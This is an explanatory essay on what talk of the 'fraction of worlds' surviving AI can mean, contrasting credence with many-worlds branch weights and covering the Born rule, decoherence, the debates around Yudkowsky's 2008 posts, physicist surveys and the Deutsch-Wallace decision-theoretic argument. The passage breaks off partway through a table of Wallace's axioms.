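# Many-worlds branch weights and talk of the "fraction of worlds" that survive AI

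## What can "we survive in 10 percent of worlds" mean?

People discussing the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) may pose to humanity say things like "we survive in 10 percent of worlds." Some say "timelines" or "branches" instead, and the percentage varies widely. The sentence can express how strongly the speaker believes that humanity will survive. It can also be a claim about the makeup of the physical universe. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and particles, every outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe.

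Percentages of this kind reached a wide public in September 2026. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction. Neither estimate mentions worlds, and people who do talk about worlds don't all mean the same thing. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that "in most timelines" superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. The essay bases this on a comparison of two of its own median estimates, four years and ten years, so its "timelines" express belief. On LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, KvmanThinking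 (2025), in *What are the surviving worlds like?*, asked about "variations of the universal wave function which still contain human-y beings". This is a question about physics, since the universal wave function is the quantum state of everything there is.

### Four readings

Read as a report of belief, the sentence means that the speaker has a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.10 that we survive. The "worlds" are the ways things might turn out for all the speaker knows, and 10 percent of the speaker's belief falls on those with survivors. The report is true if the speaker is exactly that confident. A critic may think the number is foolish given the evidence, but that is a complaint about the speaker's judgment, and no fact of quantum physics bears on it.

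A believer in many-worlds may instead mean that the future branches with survivors make up 10 percent of the total by weight. Quantum theory assigns each branch a weight, and these weights can differ enormously. On this reading, the sentence is true only if the many-worlds interpretation is correct and the branches with survivors have a tenth of the total weight. It could be true even if every forecaster put the chance of survival at 90 percent.

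"10 percent of worlds" looks most like a headcount, as in "10 percent of houses". It would then mean that one branch in ten contains survivors, regardless of the branches' weights. That can be true only if there is a definite number of branches to divide by, and the number is unstable.

Other speakers mean that if history were rerun a hundred times from some moment, humanity would survive in ten of the runs. This claim doesn't require a belief in branches, but it is incomplete until the speaker says what stays fixed from run to run and what varies, and there are at least three kinds of rerun. Even a fixed chance of survival would not determine how many runs end well. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that if someone tossed a coin forever, no single sequence of results is the one that would come about. Countless sequences might,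 with different frequencies of heads. Similarly, if each of a hundred histories had an independent 10 percent chance of ending well, exactly ten would do so only about 13 percent of the time, so "ten in a hundred" has to mean something like the average over many such batches.

It can be unclear which of these meanings a writer intends. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports in a note that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks dath ilan, a fictional civilization, would solve alignment "in 97% of worlds". Alignment is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Because dath ilan is invented, the figure is probably a credence or a claim about reruns, but the wording would fit a claim about branches just as well.

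### Amplitudes and the Born rule

In classical physics, a particle has one position at any moment. According to *The Multiverse*, a book on three proposals for a plurality of universes, a classical state gives that position, while a quantum state assigns a number to every position the particle could have. For a larger system, the quantum state assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the parts. Physicists call these numbers amplitudes. When two or more alternatives have nonzero amplitudes, the system is in a superposition of them.

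The Born rule connects amplitudes with what experimenters see. If αᵢ is the amplitude of outcome i, the probability that a measurement gives that outcome is

P(i) = |αᵢ|²

Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, which can be negative or have an imaginary part. The bars stand for the size of the number, so its square is never below zero. Take a particle with a property called spin, which a suitable detector registers as either "up" or "down", and suppose that its state is

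√0.6 |up⟩ + √0.4 |down⟩

The amplitudes are roughly 0.77 and 0.63. Their squares are 0.6 and 0.4, which add to 1. A physicist who measures many particles prepared like this one will find about 60 percent of them "up".

It may seem pointless to carry amplitudes around if only their squares show up in the results. They are needed because amplitudes can cancel one another, which probabilities cannot do. In the two-slit experiment, physicists send electrons one after another through a screen with two narrow slits and record where each lands on a second screen. Write a for the amplitude of reaching a given spot through the left slit and b for the right. The probability of a hit at that spot is

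|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + I

where I, the interference term, depends on both a and b and can be negative. At some spots it cancels most of the rest, and hardly any electrons land there. If each electron simply went through one slit or the other, with some probability for each, there would be no such term.

### Decoherence

Interference is easily disrupted. Suppose stray particles bounce off the electron on its way from the slits to the second screen. The electron and the stray particles become entangled, meaning they have a joint quantum state and neither has a complete state of its own. The interference term then has no effect on measurements of the electron alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003) explains that the hits follow the same pattern as if a detector had been at the slits. This process, by which parts of a quantum state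 stop interfering noticeably, is called decoherence.

Decoherence is usually very fast for anything much bigger than a molecule. The encyclopedia's example is a speck of dust with a radius of 10⁻⁵ centimeters floating in air. Within a nanosecond, the air suppresses interference between positions of the speck 10⁻¹² centimeters apart, a distance thousands of times smaller than an atom. According to *The Multiverse*, even dim starlight is enough to do this to a dust particle in outer space.

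Decoherence leaves a problem behind. The Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change over time, carries a superposition over from a particle to whatever measures it:

(√0.6 |up⟩ + √0.4 |down⟩) |ready⟩ → √0.6 |up⟩ |reads "up"⟩ + √0.4 |down⟩ |reads "down"⟩

The left side describes a detector waiting for the particle. The right side describes a state in which the detector has given both readings, which nobody has ever seen a detector do. Decoherence explains why the two parts of this state no longer interfere, but *The Multiverse* stresses that it removes neither of them. The traditional remedy was to add a second law, collapse, under which a measurement keeps one part of the state, selected at random with probabilities given by the Born rule, and deletes the rest.

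### Everett's proposal

In a dissertation published in 1957, Hugh Everett III proposed doing without collapse. According to Blackshaw and Franklin's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), Everett treated measurement as an ordinary physical interaction and the observer as one more physical system. Both parts of the final state are then real, one containing an observer who sees "up" and the other an observer who sees "down". Neither observer notices anything odd, because decoherence keeps the two parts from noticeably influencing each other. Bryce DeWitt developed the idea around 1970, and his work gave it the name "many worlds".

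A branch, often called an Everett branch, is a part of the universal quantum state that behaves like a separate classical history. Its weight is its squared amplitude, which the Born rule treats as a probability. In the example above, the "up" branch has weight 0.6 and the "down" branch 0.4, even though each is one of two branches. If the "up" branch divides again, the weights of the resulting branches add up to 0.6, because the Schrödinger equation keeps the total constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) calls the weight of a world its "measure of existence" and adds that people cannot feel whether it is large or small.

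Branches have no sharp boundaries. Physicists can write any quantum state as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the mathematics alone makes one of them the right one. Most supporters of many-worlds define branches by decoherence, the process by which parts of the state stop interfering with each other. Forces between objects depend on where the objects are, so the parts that stop interfering are those in which cats, detectors and people have nearly definite positions. Interference becomes tiny without quite reaching zero, and there is no exact moment when one branch becomes two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on many worlds notes that there is no precise limit to how far a cat must move before it counts as being in a different place. Blackshaw and Franklin describe branches as stable patterns within the wave function that, like other large-scale objects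 of science, are real but do not appear in the fundamental equations. They add that branching goes on "more or less continuously more or less everywhere". The physicist Lev Vaidman is the main dissenter over the definition. He prefers to define worlds by the definite states of large objects as people describe them.

Physicists and philosophers have reached no consensus on what quantum theory tells us about the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*. Blackshaw and Franklin report that many-worlds is the most popular interpretation among surveyed physicists, of those that take the theory to describe reality. They also report that its account of probability is strongly contested, because it is not obvious what a 60 percent probability of "up" could mean when "up" and "down" are both certain to occur.

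### Credence, chance and possible worlds

A person on the way to work may have a credence of 0.9 that their front door is locked. The door is either locked or not. The 0.9 describes the person's state of mind, and it would change if a neighbor called to say the door was open.

A fair coin about to be tossed has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. This is a different sort of probability, a physical chance fixed by the state of the world and the laws of physics, whatever anyone believes. (Lewis thought that coin tosses involve real chance, partly because the air molecules in the coin's path behave unpredictably, but he offered radioactive decay as a substitute example for readers who doubted this.) Once the coin has landed, the chance of heads is 1 or 0, but someone who has not looked should still have a credence of 50 percent in heads.

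The two are connected by a rule that Lewis named the Principal Principle. A person who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no information about the result that bypasses the chance, should have a credence equal to the chance. A person unsure of the chance should take an average. Lewis's example is someone who gives 27 percent credence to the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent to a chance of 35 percent, and 51 percent to a chance of 80 percent. The credence in heads should then be

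(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

The chance is not 62 percent under any of the three hypotheses. Although that number is a good summary of what this person should expect, it is a poor guess at any physical property of the coin. A similar average links credence in survival with the weight of surviving branches.

A possible world is a complete way things might be. For example, in one possible world you missed the bus this morning, and everything else is as it would have been if you had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives larger examples, such as battles that were won but might have been lost and species that survived but might have died off. Philosophers use possible worlds to analyze what "necessarily" and "possibly" mean, and Lewis defined credence as a distribution of belief over them. Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are.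 One theory holds that they are concrete things like our own world, but a person can use them to describe uncertainty without claiming that any other world exists.

Branches are a narrower class than possible worlds. They are parts of one universe under one set of laws, and all those that descend from a given moment share the same past. Possible worlds can differ over anything a person is unsure of, including the past. A historian who does not know how many people lived in ancient Rome has to consider possible worlds with different totals, but all the branches that descend from this afternoon have the same total.

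### Surviving weight

Surviving weight, written W, is the total weight of the future branches in which humanity survives, measured from a stated moment. That moment is the branch point, from which the branches under discussion are taken to divide. In symbols,

W = Σ |αᵢ|²

where the sum runs over the branches with survivors, and the weights are scaled so that all the branches descending from the branch point, with or without survivors, total 1. If W = 0.10, then "we survive in 10 percent of worlds" is true on the reading by weight.

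The figure means little without a branch point. Lewis made the same point about chance, using the example of a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. At the entrance, the walker's chance of reaching the center by noon may be 42 percent. By 11:30, after some bad turns, it has fallen to 26 percent, and by 11:45, after some good ones, it has risen to 78 percent. The walker reaches the center at 11:49, and the chance is 100 percent from then on. Each of these figures is correct for its time.

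W behaves in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quantum event some years ago split history into a careful branch of weight 0.2 and a careless branch of weight 0.8. Suppose too that humanity goes on to survive in half of the careful branch by weight and in none of the careless one. Measured from just before the event,

W = (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.10

Measured from just after the split, W is 0.5 for people in the careful branch and 0 for people in the careless one. "We survive in 10 percent of worlds" was true for everyone before the split, but afterwards it is true only for people who still measure from the earlier date. People often leave out the time when they speak of chances, and, as Lewis notes, listeners fill it in. They take the walker's chance of reaching the center to be the chance at the entrance. A remark about surviving worlds may give listeners no cue to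 which time is meant. The speaker could mean the branches that divide from today onward, or all those that share our history up to 1950.

A figure for W also needs a date by which to judge survival. Hubinger's odds covered a single decade. Humanity could still die out later in a branch where it survives the first ten years, so W over fifty years can be no higher than W over ten, measured from the same branch point.

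## How did talk of worlds and branches enter discussion of AI risk?

Talk of worlds and branches has two likely sources. Philosophers and probability theorists had used possible worlds to describe uncertainty for decades before LessWrong existed. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays LessWrong grew up around, published a series of posts arguing that quantum physics implies that other worlds are real. Many people who write about AI risk know both traditions, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed.

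### Worlds in probability theory

To calculate a probability, a mathematician first lists every way that things could turn out. Two dice can land in 36 ways, and six of these add up to seven, so the probability of a seven is 6/36, or about 17 percent. Mathematicians call the full list the sample space, and some textbooks on AI call its members possible worlds. The sample space for a forecast about AI is far too large to write out, and some of its members are more probable than others, but the probability of an event is still the sum of the probabilities of the members in which it happens. Someone trained this way can say "we roll a seven in 17 percent of worlds" without thinking of quantum theory.

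Other fields also talk about alternative possibilities. Scientific American's *Alternate Timelines Can't Help You, Quantum Physicists Say* describes how physicists study heat by imagining an "ensemble" of all the ways a collection of particles could be arranged. Evolutionary biologists ask whether a rerun of evolution would produce the same species. Outside science, "darkest timeline" trended in Google searches for a couple of hours on November 6, 2024, after the US presidential election, though most people searching for it probably didn't have Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation in mind.

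### Yudkowsky's 2008 posts

Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, wrote the quantum physics posts as part of a long course on how to reason. Some readers wondered what the physics was for, and one of the posts, *The Dilemma*, opens with that question from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky answered that he had several reasons. One, plain from the posts themselves, is that he thought probability theory settled the matter in favor of many-worlds and physicists had failed to notice.

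*If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, from May 10, 2008, is set on an alternate Earth where physicists accepted other worlds as soon as they discovered entanglement. Decades later, a young man named Huve Erett proposes collapse, and his senior colleague Biels Nohr argues against it. (The names are scrambled from Hugh Everett and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who dismissed Everett's idea.) Erett says that collapse happens when someone measures a system, but he cannot say what counts as a measurement, or what happened before there were people to make one. He then suggests that it happens when a superposition gets too large, perhaps 50 microns across. When a student reports that experimenters have just verified a superposition of that size, Erett raises the limit. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that physicists take collapse seriously because it was thought of first.

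Yudkowsky sets out the positive case for many-worlds in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*. He argues that the laws physicists have confirmed for photons, atoms and molecules imply that a person who looks at a system in superposition ends up in a superposition too. Nobody can check those laws precisely for something as large as a person, but no experiment has shown them failing, and people are made of the same particles as everything else, so observers need no special role. The other worlds therefore follow from laws that physicists already accept, and anyone who wants a single world has to add a law to get rid of the rest. This is why he thinks Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, favors many-worlds. He thinks people who apply the razor to the number of worlds have misunderstood it, because it concerns the complexity of a theory's laws, which the extra worlds do not increase.

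Yudkowsky also argues from relativity. In his example, two people light-years apart each measure one of a pair of entangled photons, with their detectors set at an angle of 20 degrees to each other. Each person is equally likely to get either result, but when they compare results, they match only 11.6 percent of the time. A theorem by the physicist John Bell rules out the obvious explanation, that the photons' results were already set before they separated. Yudkowsky concludes that if each measurement has only one outcome, some influence must travel between the two places faster than light, which conflicts with special relativity. Many-worlds needs no such influence, because both outcomes happen at both ends. He allows that the argument might contain a hidden assumption.

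In the essay, Yudkowsky also concedes a large gap in that he knows of no accepted explanation for the Born rule, though he hopes for one that requires no new law. Simply counting observers would make the odds of a quantum event with two outcomes 50–50 whatever the amplitudes, and experiments show that they aren't. He still calls the probability that there is only one Earth "pretty damned small" and says that he writes as if many-worlds were an established fact.

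Yudkowsky's *Living in Many Worlds*, from June 5, 2008, argues that believing in many worlds should change almost nothing about how a person acts. His motto, from Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*, is "It all adds up to normality." Some readers had worried that buckling a seat belt in this world might make another self leave theirs unbuckled. He replies that decisions play no special role in branching, since even a rock lying on the ground branches constantly. In each branch, people's choices shape that branch's future just as they would if it were the only one. People can't affect branches that have already split off, just as they can't help the victims of the twelfth century.

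This post also has the most direct link between the physics and the idiom. Yudkowsky says that people should nearly always make the same decision whether an event has a 90 percent probability or will happen in nine out of ten worlds. He adds that picturing the worlds may help, because people handle probabilities badly. A reader who took that advice would talk about worlds while thinking about probabilities, and would see little reason to distinguish them. The advice works well for a quantum lottery, where the probability is a branch weight. But a 90 percent credence may come from ignorance of something that is the same in every branch, in which case it gives no reason to expect the event in nine out of ten branches.

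### What the critics answered

An early objection to many-worlds concerned the Born rule. A commenter on *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* argued that all the predictive power of quantum theory lies in its probabilities, and that a theory without them is only one picture of the world among several. The commenter also complained that nothing connects a world at one moment with a world at the next. That complaint has less force if branches are defined by decoherence, because this definition picks out patterns that persist over time.

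Mitchell Porter made a fuller case on LessWrong in 2009, in *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*. Porter denied that a superposition has to contain several things. When forecasters give a 30 percent chance of rain, nobody concludes that a rainy tomorrow and a dry one both exist. Amplitudes are stranger than probabilities, but they too might come from a deeper theory in which only one history happens. Porter thought the known interpretations, including many-worlds, were too unfinished for anyone to say which was simplest, and gave the verdict "not proven."

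Yudkowsky replied in the comments that doubts about the source of the Born rule were no reason to take a single world seriously. He asked how a single-world theory could handle the two distant photons without an influence faster than light. Porter described theories in which causes also run backward in time, so that an influence passes from one photon back to the place where the pair was created, and then forward to the other. These theories show that Yudkowsky's relativity argument assumes causes run only forward in time. They give weaker support to any actual rival, since Porter was not advocating these particular theories and said that one of them, by Mark Hadley, still needed to reproduce the Schrödinger equation.

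Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies quantum computing, objected from outside the site. He was responding to the physicist David Deutsch, who compares many-worlds to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun, but his objections also apply to Yudkowsky. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), Aaronson grants that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory holds for the whole universe and no discovery ever changes it. But he thinks that condition is too uncertain to support the comparison. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the center of the solar system, whereas a single experiment could rule out the other worlds. For example, physicists have proposed putting a small object into a superposition of two states with measurably different gravity. If the expected interference failed to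 appear, there would no longer be a case for other branches. Aaronson did not doubt quantum mechanics in general, and had bet $100,000 that large quantum computers are possible. But he put the odds that the theory extends to everyday objects and to the gravity of the whole universe at about 50/50.

Yudkowsky had considered whether an undiscovered law might show up only in large objects, and thought it very unlikely. He and Aaronson therefore agree about most of the physics but disagree about how far to trust a theory at scales where nobody has tested it, which Occam's razor does not precisely determine. Aaronson's position seems safer, given that gravity still lacks a complete quantum theory.

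### Hubinger's defense

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate of extinction risk made news in 2026, wrote a defense of many-worlds in 2017 and later posted it on LessWrong. In *Multiple Worlds, One Universal Wave Function*, Hubinger says he believes the interpretation "very strongly" and basically agrees with Yudkowsky's posts. The paper reduces many-worlds to the claims that the wave function always obeys the Schrödinger equation and that it is physically real.

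Hubinger goes beyond Yudkowsky by including Everett's own argument for the Born rule. Suppose that the probability P of a branch depends only on the size of its amplitude a. Suppose also that when a branch divides into parts with amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on, the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole:

P(a) = P(a₁) + P(a₂) + …

The Schrödinger equation guarantees that the squared amplitudes add up in the same way:

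|a|² = |a₁|² + |a₂|² + …

The only sensible way to satisfy both is to make P proportional to |a|². If the total probability is 1, then P(a) = |a|².

This shows that if branches have probabilities that meet the two conditions, the Born rule gives them, but it does not show that branches have probabilities at all. Hubinger acknowledges this, remarking that without a definition of probability one might as well call P the "stallion" of the wave function. He adds that Everett, Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have supplied proofs for nearly every reasonable definition. Blackshaw and Franklin, however, describe Everett's derivation as somewhat unclear and leave open whether the later approaches support or undermine one another.

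Superposition has been tested only up to certain sizes, and Hubinger and Aaronson draw opposite lessons from this. Hubinger points out that a proof that superposition is impossible above some size would refute many-worlds, and counts each larger superposition, such as one of 60-atom carbon molecules in 1999, as a test passed. Aaronson hesitates to accept many-worlds because larger sizes remain untested.

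### Physicists and LessWrong readers

Blackshaw and Franklin state that many-worlds is the most popular of the interpretations that take quantum theory to describe reality. They base this on a survey by the journal Nature, which asked researchers which interpretation was best. Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received 1,101 responses (Gibney 2025, *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*).

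| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A property becomes definite only when an observer measures it | 36% |
| Epistemic approaches | Someone's information changes; the quantum state is not a physical thing | 17% |
| Many-worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Pilot-wave theory | A wave guides particles that have definite positions all along | 7% |
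| Spontaneous collapse | The quantum state collapses by itself, under a modified equation | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | A system's state is defined only in relation to another system | 4% |

The remaining respondents gave other answers or none. The figure for many-worlds may be slightly too high, because Nature wrongly combined it with an interpretation called consistent histories, which has no branching worlds. Only 24 percent of respondents thought that their favored interpretation was correct.

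The survey also exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's story about Huve Erett, who believes in a physical collapse that destroys real parts of the wave function. Among the respondents who preferred Copenhagen, 63 percent took the wave function to be only information about the probabilities of results, so for them there is nothing real to destroy. Yudkowsky discussed that view only briefly and dismissed it as a way of dodging the problem. He also predicted that the next generation would be amazed that anyone had still been arguing. There is little sign of that so far. A breakdown of the survey by career stage shows diverse views in every generation, according to CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025).

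LessWrong readers have been much more likely to favor many-worlds. The *2011 Survey Results*, from 1,090 people, give an average credence of 56.5 percent and a median of 65 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Nature's, which count favorites. But at least half of those who answered gave many-worlds 65 percent or more, so they must have considered it the most likely interpretation. Only 15 percent of Nature's respondents favored it. Later surveys of LessWrong readers found somewhat lower averages, about 48 percent in 2014 and 50 percent in 2023.

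Yudkowsky's posts probably account for some of this enthusiasm. In 2011, people with stronger ties to the site gave many-worlds higher credence, with ties measured by their time there, their standing with other users and how many of Yudkowsky's essays they had read. The posts may have persuaded them, or people who already liked such ideas may have stayed longer. Technical knowledge seems to have mattered little. In one of the site's surveys, people who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation gave many-worlds 54.3 percent on average and the others gave it 51.3 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce.

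### What people writing about AI risk have meant

Some writers on AI risk clearly mean physical branches. KvmanThinking, for example, asked in 2025 about surviving variations of the universal wave function. An article co-written by Alexey Turchin supposes that the pessimists about AI are right and that humanity nevertheless "survives through quantum luck." It recommends long-term shares in a company heavily invested in AI, such as Microsoft, because the investor can collect only if humanity survives. The reasoning is open to challenge, but it plainly depends on the physics. Yudkowsky's influence on this kind of writing is easy to see. *If physics is many-worlds, does ethics matter?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer professes to know little physics, cites him as a supporter of many-worlds.

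Others use talk of worlds to describe their own uncertainty, as *My AI Opinions* does with the phrase "most timelines." (In AI forecasting, "timelines" often means estimates of when some capability will arrive.) Because LessWrong writers don't know how hard alignment is, they contrast worlds where it is easy with worlds where it is hard. Yudkowsky's *Death with Dignity* (2022) also uses "world" to discuss belief when it urges readers not to plan as if they lived in a more convenient world than the real one. Other remarks, such as the figure of 97 percent of worlds for the fictional dath ilan, could refer to either uncertainty or many-worlds branches.

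People who believe in many-worlds can discuss risk without talking about worlds or branches. In September 2026, Hubinger, who strongly believes in many-worlds, gave odds of extinction without mentioning worlds. Respondents to the 2011 LessWrong survey, most of them sympathetic to many-worlds, gave a plain percentage when asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90 percent of people.

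"Worlds" and "timelines" would almost certainly have turned up in discussions of AI risk without many-worlds, since forecasters, philosophers and disappointed voters all use them. "Everett branch" comes from quantum physics and would not exist without it, although people also use it loosely for any possibility, and LessWrong members have argued about whether they should. Many-worlds seems to have made "worlds" and "timelines" more popular on LessWrong and given some writers a literal meaning for them, but nobody appears to have counted how often each meaning occurs. If an experiment of the kind Aaronson describes refuted many-worlds, the forecast in *My AI Opinions* could stay the same, but KvmanThinking's question would no longer refer to anything real.

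## If every outcome happens, why should anyone bet by branch weight?

Suppose physicists could calculate the total weight of the future branches in which humanity survives, and it came to 0.10. In a universe with a single history, a 10 percent chance of survival would be terrible news, because humanity would probably die out. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes are certain to happen, in different branches. The 0.10 then describes the size of amplitudes, and it should affect people's hopes and plans only if they have a reason to treat branch weight as a probability.

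Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, separates two problems. The incoherence problem is that there seems to be nothing for a probability to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experiment whose two outcomes have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in ordinary quantum mechanics. If many-worlds is true, both outcomes will happen, and an experimenter who knows the quantum state already knows this, so there is no relevant fact left to be uncertain of. The quantitative problem is that even if probabilities do make sense, we still have to explain why they should be 1/3 and 2/3. The fact that both outcomes happen might suggest one half for each.

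Everett's argument for the Born rule helps only with the quantitative problem, since it assumes that branches have probabilities. In 1999 David Deutsch proposed a way to tackle both problems, and David Wallace turned it into a formal proof, which he published in 2010 and again in a 2012 book. They ask how a rational person who believed in many-worlds would bet. If rationality required that person to bet by branch weight, as gamblers bet by probability, then weight would serve as a probability in making decisions.

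### Betting without probabilities

Decision theory studies how to choose when an option could turn out in several ways. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility. You multiply the utility of each result, meaning how much you want it, by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that this rule follows from simpler principles, such as that someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Anyone whose preferences obey all the principles will choose as though they had probabilities and utilities and were following the rule.

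Savage's theorem does not determine which probabilities a person should have. Someone who gives an apparently fair coin a 99 percent probability of heads can obey every principle in it. The Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that credence should match known chance, rules this out. Wallace points out that philosophers assume that rule and do not derive it. He claims that a believer in many-worlds can prove that known branch weights should guide choices.

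In the many-worlds version, a bet assigns prizes to branches. If you bet five dollars on "up" before a spin measurement, some of your successors (later people who descend from you) will gain five dollars and others will lose five. Even though nothing is uncertain, you still have a decision to make, because you have to weigh the gain to some against the loss to others.

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, imagines a game in which a quantum measurement sets the payoff. The value of the game is the guaranteed payoff that the player would accept in its place. He assumes that two payoffs received separately are worth the same as their sum. He also assumes that if one player gains whatever the other loses, the values of the game to the two players add to zero.

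Take a game that pays 10 units of utility on one outcome and 4 on the other, with equal amplitudes, and call its value V. The player on the other side receives −10 or −4, so that side is worth −V. Now give that player an extra 14 units whatever happens. The payoffs become 4 and 10, and the package is worth 14 − V. But this is the original game with the payoffs swapped, and since the amplitudes are equal, the swap should make no difference. Therefore

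V = 14 − V

and V = 7. The player values the game at the average of the payoffs, exactly as if each outcome had a probability of one half, and none of the assumptions mentioned probability.

Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, argued that Deutsch's derivation failed because it contained hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, replied that the flaw they had found disappears if many-worlds is assumed from the start, as he thought Deutsch's proof required. He did find an unstated assumption, which he called measurement neutrality. It holds that a rational player does not care how a measurement is carried out, provided that the quantum state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because two ways of measuring the same quantity can produce very different patterns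 of branching. Wallace later derived measurement neutrality from other axioms, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of those axioms.

### Equal weights

Wallace's simplest case has two bets on one spin measurement. Bet A gives a prize if the result is "up", and bet B gives the same prize if it is "down". If the amplitudes are α and β, the bets lead to these states:

A: α |up⟩ |prize⟩ + β |down⟩ |no prize⟩

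B: α |up⟩ |no prize⟩ + β |down⟩ |prize⟩

Next, the successors erase the result. They might throw away the particle and the detector after paying out the prize, without noting what the detector read. Only the prize and a blank record remain:

A, erased: α |blank⟩ |prize⟩ + β |blank′⟩ |no prize⟩

B, erased: β |blank⟩ |prize⟩ + α |blank′⟩ |no prize⟩

If α and β are equal, these are the same physical state. The rest of the argument works back from that equality to the original bets.

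The successors do not mind erasing the result, because it changes nobody's prize. It may cause further branching, but the axiom of branching indifference is that rational people do not care about branching as such. A second axiom, diachronic consistency, is that people must agree in advance with the preferences their successors will have. The person choosing a bet should therefore value A the same as A erased, and B the same as B erased. A third axiom, state supervenience, is that acts that produce the same physical state have the same value. A erased and B erased are therefore equally good, and so are A and B. Someone who cared more about the "up" branch than the "down" branch would have preferred A, so a rational person must care about them equally.

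α and β need only have the same size. They can differ in phase, the feature that lets amplitudes cancel one another, because the successors can erase that difference too.

Symmetry arguments like this are as old as probability theory. People give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because the faces are alike. But in a world with one history, something about how the die is thrown must favor the face that comes up, so the symmetry is incomplete. Wallace argues that many-worlds removes this obstacle because both results of the spin measurement happen, so nothing has to favor one of them.

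### Weights of 2/3 and 1/3

Unequal weights are harder, because swapping the prizes no longer gives the same state. Suppose bet C gives a prize in a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing in a branch of weight 1/3:

C: √(2/3) |up⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |no prize⟩

Bet D uses a system with three equally weighted outcomes and gives the prize on two of them:

D: √(1/3) |1⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/3) |2⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/3) |3⟩ |no prize⟩

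Suppose the successor who wins in C makes another measurement, with two equally weighted results and nothing at stake. This splits the winning branch into two, each with an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). C now has three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with prizes. Once the successors have erased the results, C and D lead to the same state.

Branching indifference means that the winner in C does not mind making the extra measurement. Diachronic consistency means that the person choosing the bet does not mind either, so C is worth as much as D. The three branches of D have equal weights, so each must count for a third, by the argument from bets A and B. If the winner gets a prize worth 9 units and the loser gets nothing, both bets are worth 6. The heavier branch in C therefore counts for twice as much as the lighter one, even though each is a single branch.

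### Weights that are not fractions

This method works for any weights that are ratios of whole numbers, since a branch of weight 5/8 can divide into five equal parts and one of weight 3/8 into three. But a weight can also be irrational, such as 1/√2 (about 0.7071), and no finite number of equal branches gives exactly that share.

When a weight is not a fraction, Deutsch finds the game's value by bounding it between fractions. Suppose a prize worth 1 unit has weight 0.7071... Before the measurement, a physical process could shift a little amplitude toward the prize and raise its weight to the fraction 0.708. The player would welcome this, so the original game is worth no more than 0.708. By the same reasoning, a shift down to 0.707 shows that the game is worth no less than 0.707. Since there are fractions as close as you like to any number, the bounds can be tightened until 0.7071... is the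 only possible value.

Wallace's proof assumes that people can split a branch in any proportions, so it needs no such squeeze at this point. If one bet gives the prize in a single branch of weight 0.7071 and another gives it in two branches of weights 0.4 and 0.3071, the winner of the first can split their branch to match. By the same reasoning, any two bets that give each prize the same total weight are equally good.

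The same result implies that nobody may completely ignore a branch with a weight above zero. Someone who cared nothing about a branch of weight 0.001 would have to care nothing about any other branch of that weight. A thousand such branches could make up the person's whole future, and then they would care about nothing at all.

The last step is to assign each prize a utility, with 1 for the best prize and 0 for the worst. To find the utility of a prize in between, we compare it with a bet that gives the best prize in some branches and the worst prize in the rest. The prize's utility is the total weight the best-prize branches would need for the bet to be exactly as good as getting that prize for certain. Wallace then proves that a person who obeys his axioms always chooses the bet with the highest expected utility, calculated using branch weights in place of probabilities.

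His ten axioms fall into two groups. Four concern the acts available, which he calls richness axioms, and six concern rational preference.

| Axiom | In plain words | Where the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | People can give any prize to the successors in any branch | Setting up the bets |
| Branching availability | People can split a branch into parts of any chosen weights | Splitting the winning branch of C |
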